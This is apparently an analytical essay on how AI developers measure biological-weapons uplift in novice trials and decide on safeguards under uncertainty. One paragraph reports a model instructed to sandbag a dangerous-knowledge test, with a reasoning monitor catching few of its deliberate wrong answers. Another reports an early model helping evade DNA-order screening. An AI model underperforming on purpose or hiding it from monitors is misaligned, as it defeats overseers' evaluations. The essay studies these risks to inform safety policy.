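Writing a laboratory protocol is a task somewhere between an exam and an experiment. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI scores protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

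Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this result as success being "almost five times more likely" with a model. That would be about right if hardly anyone succeeded without one. UK AISI gives the odds ratio but not the success rates, and the table shows how much the increase in likelihood depends on those rates.

| Success without a model | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio | Gain in points |
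|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

The same finding could therefore be well above or well below a threshold of 2.8, like the one Anthropic used for its planning trial.

UK AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This shows that novices can do such tasks with a model, but not how many would have succeeded without one. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence that the model helped, because persistent people probably both ask more questions and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success.

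RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a more recent trial for AISI. RAND ran the randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much AI helps non-expert hackers.

### Biases in both directions

Poor prompting and outdated models hide uplift in a trial because they hold back only the group with the model. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models, but an attacker could spend months practicing. By the time the results came out, an attacker could also have used a newer model.

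Weak motivation probably also hides some uplift. Most of the people who answered exam-style questions for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff who got no bonus for a right answer and could stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. Someone with a serious purpose would ask again or try another model, but would also search the internet harder. More motivation would therefore improve the control group's results too.

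A short trial can exaggerate uplift as well as understate it. People usually expect it to understate uplift, since a real attacker could work with a model for a year, whereas the laboratory trial gave participants 156 hours and banned them from studying at home. But suppose a task takes everyone six weeks with a model and ten weeks without one. In an eight-week trial, everyone with the model would succeed and nobody without it would, while in a 12-week trial everyone in both groups would succeed. The model saves four weeks in both cases, which may matter, but the shorter trial makes the task look impossible without AI.

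Other features of the laboratory trial make novices look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The trial supplied equipment, materials, defined goals and DNA checks with results within a day, all of which an attacker would have to arrange alone. If only one person in five could arrange all this, a gain of ten percentage points among people with a laboratory would shrink to two points among everyone who tries.

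The ratio wouldn't change in that example. If the model also helped people set up a laboratory, the trial would understate the ratio, though it might still overstate the absolute gain. Supplying a useful document can hide uplift on either measure, as may have happened in the virology design exercise. So a developer can't assume that the biases cancel out, or that a given bias has the same direction for every measure.

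### Compared with what?

An uplift figure also depends on what people would use without the model. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, Google's uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's doesn't specify one. Most trials give the comparison group today's internet without AI.

Keeping AI out of the control group is hard. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the devices and the network. They let the control group read online forums but not post in them, and blocked email and messaging. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a Google search option that leaves out AI summaries, but couldn't rule out that some people used a model elsewhere.

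Even if a study completely blocked its control group from using AI, the group would differ from novices in 2021 in two ways, and both differences will probably grow. The web now has five more years of papers and videos, along with a lot of AI-written text, which helps the control group and makes the uplift over 2021 look too small. But people used to asking chatbots may have become worse at searching without them, which would make the uplift look too large.

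The other option is to compare a new model with everything a person could use today, including other models. Reflection did this when it tested its Beam model against Kimi K3. The argument for this option is that safeguards on one more model won't stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere. This argument works for a single release but fails when every developer uses it.

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and each new model raises the success rate to 1.2 times the rate with the best earlier model. The smallest uplift of concern is a doubling.

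| Model | Success rate | Ratio to the previous best | Ratio to the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Sixth | 14.9% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Tenth | 31.0% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

None of the ten models comes close to doubling novices' chance of success compared with the best earlier model. But the fourth model crosses the threshold when the comparison is with the internet alone, and by the tenth, novices are six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

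A developer that tests each model only against the previous one would probably get a long run of nonsignificant results. Detecting the first model's improvement, from 5% to 6%, with 80% power would take about 6,400 people per group, compared with about 24 per group for the total improvement, from 5% to 31%.

Comparing against whatever other models are available can also lead to circular reasoning. If two developers have equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that releasing its own without safeguards adds no uplift, because the other model is available. If both reason this way, attackers get the full uplift, which the developers could have prevented by both adding safeguards.

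The exception is a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work). Nobody can withdraw such a model, because anyone can keep a copy, and UK AISI notes that users can cheaply remove its trained refusals. It is therefore part of what attackers already have. AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the comparison group has access to open models, a closed model that crosses the threshold at its release could fall back below it within a year while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

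A fixed comparison is therefore better for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. Comparing a model with what attackers already have is still useful for the narrower question of how much harm the model's safeguards would prevent.

### From a proxy score to real success

A developer that wants to use a proxy task has to know how often people who pass it would succeed for real. If we assume that nobody who fails the proxy would succeed, the calculation is:

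real success rate = share who pass the proxy × share of those who would succeed for real

The second share can differ between the groups. Suppose 10% of novices write a feasible protocol without a model, and 30% of them could carry it out, so 3% succeed overall. With a model, another 30% of novices write a feasible protocol, but they are less capable, and only one in thirty of them could carry it out. That adds one percentage point, so 4% succeed. The model has quadrupled the pass rate on paper and raised real success by a third. (This assumes that the model gives no help in the laboratory itself.)

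A study could estimate these shares by taking a random sample from both groups, including people who passed on paper and people who failed, and having them all attempt a harmless version of the task in the laboratory. UK AISI's laboratory checks are a useful start, but they test whether a protocol can work, not how often the novice who wrote it could make it work. Researchers would also have to repeat the study as models improve, because better advice from a model during the experiment would raise the second share as well.

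The laboratory result is only a proxy for the ability to make a real weapon. Hong and colleagues had to decide how much harmless virus counted as success. After the trial, but before they knew who had used the models, they lowered the required amount to a fifth of the original figure because of constraints in the experiment. That was reasonable, but the success rate depends on the amount they chose. Applying the result to a real weapon would also require estimates for the steps the trial left out.

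A developer can't apply a threshold from one task to another. If it used a ratio of 2.8 everywhere, the models of mid-2025 would have crossed it on the virology troubleshooting questions, where the ratio was 5.4, but not on a typical laboratory task, where it was 1.42. No model could have crossed it on the virology design exercise, because the control group scored 58%, which limits the ratio to 1.7.

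In the example with the protocols, suppose the smallest uplift of concern is a doubling of real success, from 3% to 6%. Each extra novice who passes the written task has a one in thirty chance of real success, so real success doubles only if the written pass rate rises tenfold, to 100%. The threshold would therefore be a ratio of 10 on the written task and 2 in a trial that measured real success. A developer that used 10 for both would take no action over a model that raised real success from 3% to 25%. If it used 2 for both, it would treat a model that doubled the written pass rate as dangerous, even though real success would rise only from 3% to 3.3%.

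## Who has to prove what: ruling a model in or out

A developer can choose a sensible task and threshold and still get an inconclusive result. The burden of proof then determines how the developer treats the model. A rule-in burden means treating the model as below the threshold until evidence shows that it has crossed it, while a rule-out burden means treating the model as above the threshold until evidence shows that it hasn't.

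In the hypothetical trial where 5 of 100 novices succeeded without the model and 10 of 100 succeeded with it, the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.7 to 5.6. Suppose the smallest uplift of concern is a doubling. To rule the model in, the whole interval would have to lie above 2. To rule it out, the whole interval would have to lie below 2. Neither is true, so a developer with a rule-in burden adds no safeguards, and one with a rule-out burden adds them. The two developers agree on the data, the statistics and how much uplift is too much. (The significance rule is a weaker kind of rule-in burden, because the interval only has to lie above 1.)

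The burdens of proof lead to different decisions whenever a trial is inconclusive, as most trials of this size are. The table shows how often the interval would fall entirely above or entirely below 2, assuming that 5% of novices succeed without the model.

| Success rate with the model | Conclusive with 100 people per group | Conclusive with 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no uplift) | 19% | 94% |
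| 10% (exactly a doubling) | 3% | 5% |
| 20% (four times as high) | 24% | over 99% |

Suppose a developer must add safeguards unless a trial rules out uplift of concern. With 100 people per group, it would add them to a harmless model about four times in five. If it must add safeguards only when the trial rules such uplift in, then about three times in four it would add none to a model that quadruples novices' success rate. A much larger trial solves both problems, except for models whose true effect is close to the smallest uplift of concern.

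### The gap between two lines

Anthropic's planning trial and its long virology tasks in 2025 each had a lower and an upper cutoff. On the virology tasks, a score between the two meant that more testing was needed.

Two lines make sense because no test can reliably distinguish a model just below a line from one just above it. But more testing can take months, and the developer needs a rule to follow until it is done. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it said its policy required stronger safeguards both for models that had reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

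That is a rule-out burden with a safety margin. The margin is reasonable, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, but it is hard to measure. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods.

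Google's "tracked" level is also a middle zone, but it covers moderately dangerous models rather than uncertain results. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, models at this level trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation before they reach a critical level. A developer unsure whether a model is at the tracked or the critical level would still need a burden of proof.

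### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards (ASL-3) before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Its result of 2.53 in the planning trial was below the lower line of 2.8, but not by enough to establish whether it needed the stronger safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it with the ordinary safeguards.

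After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and before it had Opus 4's results, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start improving them in practice. These are good reasons, but the early decision makes it hard to tell how much the trial mattered. If Opus 4 had scored 1.5 instead of 2.53, Anthropic might have released it with the same protections.

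The precaution also imposed a fairly small burden. The main safeguard was a set of models, called classifiers, that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block few legitimate requests, and it offered exemptions to vetted users. It also said it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

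### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code to complete tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) had already reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach that level.

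OpenAI argued that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold. It already considered its previous models to be "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. Comparing each model only with the last one could miss this cumulative gain.

The test results gave the decision mixed support. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. At finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models compared but below the median expert. SecureBio found it roughly as good as the earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required combining several sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

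OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. They thought it could help users significantly, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and good judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set back even semi-experienced people by months. The experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice, but their findings overall wouldn't have been enough to rule the model in under a threshold about novices.

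A weakness of OpenAI's argument is that it can't easily be used to rule a model out. If the last model was on the cusp, any better model crosses the threshold, however small the improvement. OpenAI didn't put a figure on "the cusp", so nobody else can judge how close the earlier models were. OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

### What the 2026 decisions rest on

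OpenAI was still using precautionary language in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company considered red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory trials with people, and ran four automated tests of laboratory knowledge. The card gives each automated test an "indicative threshold" based on expert performance.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
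|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. In effect, this applies a rule-out burden to each question. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, the adjustment added 16 to the model's 38 correct answers, which put it over the threshold. This was probably fair, because the model got 38 of the other 44 questions right (86%), although the ones it refused may have been harder.

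With this adjustment, three of the four scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High. But the company thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between models, and is considering retiring them. Astra is above the threshold on one of the remaining two tests and below it on the other. OpenAI doesn't say how many thresholds a model has to exceed.

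Trials with novices could still overturn the decision. OpenAI writes that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", but doesn't say what result would be enough. A null result like Active Site's could therefore lead to another argument about what the trial had ruled out.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also both High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests behind the High threshold and those behind Critical, the level above it. Some of the new tests measure what the model can do on its own and have little to do with novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent methods in computational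 biology, or carry out a simulated laboratory workflow.

Anthropic's wording has become firmer over time. In May 2025, it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the novice threshold. In June 2026, it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it wrote that it "judge[d]" Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them. Treating a model as having crossed the threshold is a decision about safeguards, which a developer can defend by pointing to the risk of being wrong, but the factual claim that a model has crossed it needs evidence.

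Anthropic's doubts are now mostly about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had required Mythos 5 to be "sufficiently far below" CB-2, as it required of models near the novice threshold in 2025, the model would arguably have failed because the judgment was so unclear.

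Some suspected misuse reported in the news involves scientists rather than novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. A novice trial would provide little evidence of how much a model helps people like that.

### From thresholds to overall risk

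Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now requires Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. In one of these reports, Anthropic discusses how people use its models, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, and then gives an "overall assessment of risk" for each kind of threat.

The policy still has thresholds, but the main question is now how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, which is closer to what people care about. A model that greatly helps novices may pose less risk than one that helps them less, if the first model's safeguards stop nearly all of them and anyone can remove the second's. An uplift trial measures only one part of the remaining risk, so a developer with an alarming result can still conclude that the overall risk is low if it believes its safeguards work well enough.

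Anthropic was already changing its practice because models were hard to rule out. Two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. The approach resembles the one Anthropic took with Opus 4, though this threshold doesn't concern biology. In both cases, Anthropic couldn't be confident that the model was below the threshold, so it did some of what a crossing would have required.

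In its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also says it combined public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment to estimate the harm from possible attacks. It calls these estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them to decide which scenarios matter most.

### The case for precaution

The main argument for a rule-out burden is that a missed crossing could do far more harm than a false alarm. The most important practical argument is speed. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. An eight-week laboratory trial started on the first day of access would have ended nearly five weeks after the release. Under a strict rule-in burden, the public would have had the model without the stronger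 safeguards until then, and for longer if the trial was inconclusive.

Requiring proof that a model crosses the threshold also gives developers a reason to run tiny trials, or none at all. Since the developer has the model, the money and most of the data, it makes sense to require the developer to show that the model falls below the threshold.

Low scores may also become harder to trust. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those given by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform on its own initiative. But a developer that uses a low score to rule a model out has to know that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

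A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability sometimes confirms it soon afterward. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and by September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Such a finding is easier to reach in cybersecurity because testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated computer, but they cannot safely run the equivalent test with novices and a biological weapon.

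### Can anyone meet a rule-out burden?

A common reply is that a rule-out burden may be impossible to meet. Nobody can prove that a model gives no help, so the burden makes sense only if it specifies the smallest uplift that matters. Even then, ruling out a doubling of the Active Site trial's 6.6% baseline takes about 12,000 people per group if the true ratio is 1.8, compared with 365 if the model makes no difference. A model just below the threshold could therefore almost never pass.

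Developers used to have an easier way to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Righetti points out in the post for METR that when models did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could use the scores as evidence that the risk was low. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

The objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models. Anthropic cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 in 2025, so the burden of proof did distinguish between models. And if the safeguards have few drawbacks, it matters little that some models just below the threshold get them unnecessarily.

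### When a precaution becomes permanent

A second objection is that provisional decisions tend to stay in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the stronger safeguards from Opus 4. By 2026, it was using Opus 4 as the standard for deciding which later models needed those safeguards, even though it had only failed to rule that model out. OpenAI took a precaution in July 2025 and still called it a precaution 14 months later, when applying it to a much stronger model.

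This is partly because the models kept improving. By the time anyone could have run a large trial of Opus 4, ruling it out would have mattered little for newer models. But a developer that has already added safeguards as a precaution also has less reason to run a trial, since it gains little from learning that they were needed.

The burden on legitimate researchers can also grow. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" because it is hard to tell dangerous research from ordinary research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the blocked queries went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never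 asked about biology, so it hides how constantly a biologist would have run into the safeguards.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Anthropic invited biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without some of the safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So a developer can make a precaution less burdensome without first proving that the model is below the threshold.

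It would help if developers published the result that would reverse each precautionary decision and a date for reviewing it. Without these, "precautionary" can mean anything from a few months of extra care to a permanent rule that no evidence could change.

### Checking an overall judgment

Outsiders can check whether 2.53 is below 2.8, even if they doubt that 2.8 is the right number. A claim that the overall risk is low is much harder to check, because it depends on many estimates and on how the developer weighed them. Two careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree without either making an identifiable mistake.

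Reviewers with access to the model can still find specific problems. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate filters switched off and asked for help evading the screening of DNA orders. The model rarely refused, although earlier pre-release models had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio also found no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities. The tests were a useful outside check, but 18 days isn't long enough to measure how much the model would help novices in a laboratory.

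Reviewers who have only the published evidence can check less. The outside commentary on Mythos 5.1, for example, was written without access to the non-public results behind Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an audit, and since April 2026 it has also had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Such an audit could help a lot if the reviewers get the underlying data and can publish their disagreements.

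### Trials twice a year

Righetti's proposal to run large trials about twice a year, and more often over time, is a compromise between running one for every model and running none. Developers would keep using quick automated tests for each release, and the trials would show whether those tests still indicate what novices can do. Righetti also suggests that if decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run one continuous trial and keep recruiting participants as new models come out.

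Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them. Money is less of an obstacle. Righetti compares the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million with $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench and about $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, which several large developers could easily share, or government institutes could run the trials.

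Righetti adds that most of the costs are fixed, so including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true of the logistics, but getting reliable statistics on each model separately takes many more participants. In the Active Site trial, all 77 people in one group could use any of the models. If the organisers had split them between three models, each model would have had about 26 people, and at a 6.6% success rate only one or two people per model would have completed the core tasks.

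It may also be hard to use the trials to calibrate the quick tests. Two trials a year would give only four comparisons in two years, and developers keep replacing tests as models outgrow them. If OpenAI retires two of its four tests, for example, a trial linking scores on those two to novices' success would be of little use for the next model. Developers could reduce this problem by running old and new tests side by side for a while.

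The proposal depends on releases being reversible. A developer that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable in that case, as long as misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the developer can't take the release back, if the stakes between trials are too high, or if the next trial is too far away. A developer can't take back published weights, so it would need the evidence before releasing them.

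Releasing even a closed model is only partly reversible, because tighter safeguards don't take back what people have already learned from it. Righetti's other recommendation, that developers build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, therefore matters just as much. Developers should also think in advance about which results would trigger those safeguards. Building them early takes months of engineering but doesn't restrict any users, so a developer can reasonably start on much weaker evidence than it would need to switch them on.

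The same schedule would also work for a developer that had to show its model was below the threshold. Reversibility would be less of a problem because the safeguards would already be on, and the trial would show whether the developer could relax them. If the quick tests were wrong in the meantime, the usual result would be six months of unnecessary refusals.

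## Decision rules compared on the same trials

After deciding who must prove what, a developer still has to decide how strong the proof must be. Most trials use a 5% significance level or a 95% interval. Choosing either requires a judgment about weapons as well as statistics, because it sets how much risk of one error the developer will accept to reduce the risk of the other: wrongly concluding that a model crosses the threshold, or wrongly concluding that it does not.

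### Values in the error rates

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question. Someone who checks whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

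In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) applied the argument to rat studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study of a given size, a stricter significance level gives fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which leave the public exposed. A larger study reduces both, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. The same trade-off applies to uplift trials, which cost about as much.

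The obvious objection is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let someone else decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting a probability itself means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His reply is clever but doesn't show much, because a researcher can report a probability of 13%, explain how uncertain the figure is, and leave people with different values to act on it differently.

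Douglas's better reply is that value judgments come in before anyone calculates a probability. Three evaluations of the same rat liver slides found tumours in 20, 27 and 9 of the 50 rats at one dose. The paper industry had requested the last evaluation, in which seven pathologists couldn't agree and took majority votes. Counting every borderline case as a tumour protects the public at industry's expense, and counting none does the reverse. Uplift trials involve similar judgments, such as how much harmless virus counts as success or how many marks a rubric gives for an obvious step.

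Blind grading removes some of this influence, but only if graders can't guess which group they are grading. Douglas points out that the livers of rats given higher doses showed signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which group each liver came from. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer, which could also have let graders guess the group.

So a trial can't be free of value judgments. The most important one is how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to raise a false alarm, and a developer can write that down as a number.

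### The expected-loss rule

Douglas cites the philosopher Carl Hempel, who pointed out that any rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes, and that nobody can say whether the rule is a good one without putting a value on each. For a capability threshold, the losses look like this:

| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds safeguards | 0 | C (false alarm) |
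| Developer adds none | L (missed crossing) | 0 |

C is the cost of safeguards that weren't needed, including worse answers for honest researchers. L is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, adding safeguards has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and adding none has an expected loss of pL. The developer should add them when:

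pL > (1 − p)C

p > C / (C + L)

Only the ratio of L to C matters, so the developer doesn't have to put a dollar value on either. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If missing a crossing is ten times as bad as acting needlessly, it should act when the probability of a crossing is above 1/11, or about 9%. If missing one is a hundred times as bad, the cutoff is 1/101, or about 1%.

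A significance level can't be used as p, although people often read it that way. Rudner does so in a footnote, which says that someone who uses the 5% level will be wrong once in twenty times in the long run. That is the error rate only among models that make no difference. Suppose developers run trials with 80% power on 1,000 models, 100 of which help novices. They will get 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms, so 36% of the significant results will be wrong. With 20% power, 69% would be wrong.

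### A worked example from the laboratory trial

The 2025 Active Site trial is one of the few with a published probability distribution for the uplift. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task of the kind tested, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The chance that the true ratio exceeds a given line can be worked out roughly by assuming that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96. Their midpoint is 0.33, and since a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, the standard deviation is 1.26/3.92, or 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%. For 2.8, the distance is 2.17 standard deviations and the chance is about 1.5%. (The same curve gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all,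 close to the 86% that Hong and colleagues got from the full analysis.)

| Smallest uplift of concern | Chance of a higher true ratio | If L is 10 times C | If L is 100 times C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13% | add safeguards | add safeguards |
| 2.8 times | 1.5% | don't | add safeguards |

These figures apply to mid-2025 models and one typical laboratory task. They provide little evidence about late-2026 models, and building a weapon would require many tasks.

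The answer changes if the line applies to the whole core sequence of three tasks, which is closer to what an attacker would need. The pooled estimate for the sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The chance of more than a doubling is about 7%, below the 9% at which a developer would act if it considered a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that considered a missed crossing a hundred times as bad would still act if its line were a doubling, but not if it were 2.8, because the chance of exceeding 2.8 is only about 0.6%.

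A developer doesn't need a precise value for L/C to decide whether to act. On the typical task, with a doubling as the threshold, acting makes sense if a missed crossing is at least 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. On the core sequence, it makes sense at about 12 times. Someone who puts the ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 500 would both act in either case.

The calculation treats a ratio of 2.1 as just as dangerous as a ratio of 6, and a ratio of 1.9 as harmless. A more careful version would weight each possible ratio by the harm it would do. If harm is proportional to novices' chance of success, only the average ratio matters. An average of 1.42 means 42% more expected harm from novices, and the developer can compare that with the cost of safeguards without setting a threshold. But the comparison requires an estimate of the harm novices would do without the model, and those estimates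 vary enormously.

### Five rules and four trials

The expected-loss rule is one of five that developers have used or could use. In each, "the line" means the smallest uplift of concern.

1. **Significant difference.** Add safeguards if people with the model do better on the main outcome and the one-sided p-value is below 0.05.
2. **Point estimate.** Add safeguards if the measured uplift is above the line.
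3. **Upper bound.** Add safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% interval is below the line.
4. **Expected loss.** Add safeguards if the probability that the true uplift is above the line is greater than C/(C + L).
5. **Middle zone.** Add safeguards if the whole 95% interval is above the line, add none if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise test more.

The middle zone that Anthropic used for its long virology tasks in 2025 was simpler, because it made no allowance for chance.

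The table shows whether each rule would have called for stronger safeguards. Of the four organisations, only Anthropic had set an uplift threshold, 2.8 times, before it had its results. For Active Site, the table uses a doubling on the core sequence as the threshold.

| Rule | OpenAI 2024 | RAND 2024 | Anthropic 2025 (Opus 4) | Active Site 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | no with correction, yes on total accuracy alone | no | yes | no |
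| Point estimate | no line to apply | no | no | no |
| Upper bound | no line to apply | only if the line is below 0.8 points | yes | yes |
| Expected loss, L = 10C | no line to apply | no, for a line at half a point | yes | no |
| Expected loss, L = 100C | no line to apply | yes, for a line at half a point | yes | yes |
| Middle zone | no line to apply | test more if the line is below 0.8 points, otherwise no | test more | test more |

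OpenAI's column is mostly empty because the company had no threshold. It offered its raw data for download, so only a decision about how many points of accuracy matter is missing. A rough limit can still be worked out from its footnote, according to which one total accuracy result would have been significant if tested on its own. If that result was the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was at most about 0.52, and the upper end of the interval was at most about 1.9. GPT-4 would then have counted as below a two-point threshold under the upper-bound rule. OpenAI wrote that more work was needed to find out how much extra access to information would merit serious concern.

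The RAND study had no threshold either, but its point estimate was negative, which is below any threshold a developer would choose. The interval for the two chatbots combined ran from −1.2 to +0.8 points on the nine-point scale. If every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, there was about a 7% chance that the true gain was more than half a point.

The results of the rules differ most for Claude Opus 4. The difference in scores is significant whatever the unexplained "±" means, but the ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8, so a developer using the point estimate would have released the model with ordinary safeguards. The chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is between 30% and 43%, depending on what "±" means. That is far above 9%, so the result of the expected-loss rule is clear even though nobody outside Anthropic knows how precise the trial was.

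### The values hidden in the other rules

Several of these rules amount to the expected-loss rule with an unstated value of L/C. The comparison works if we treat a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value, which is roughly right when researchers start with no strong expectations.

| Decision | Happens when the chance of a crossing is above | Implied view |
|---|---|---|
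| Act because the whole interval is above the line | 97.5% | a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing |
| Act because the point estimate is above the line | 50% | the two are equally bad |
| Act because the upper end is above the line | 2.5% | a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm |

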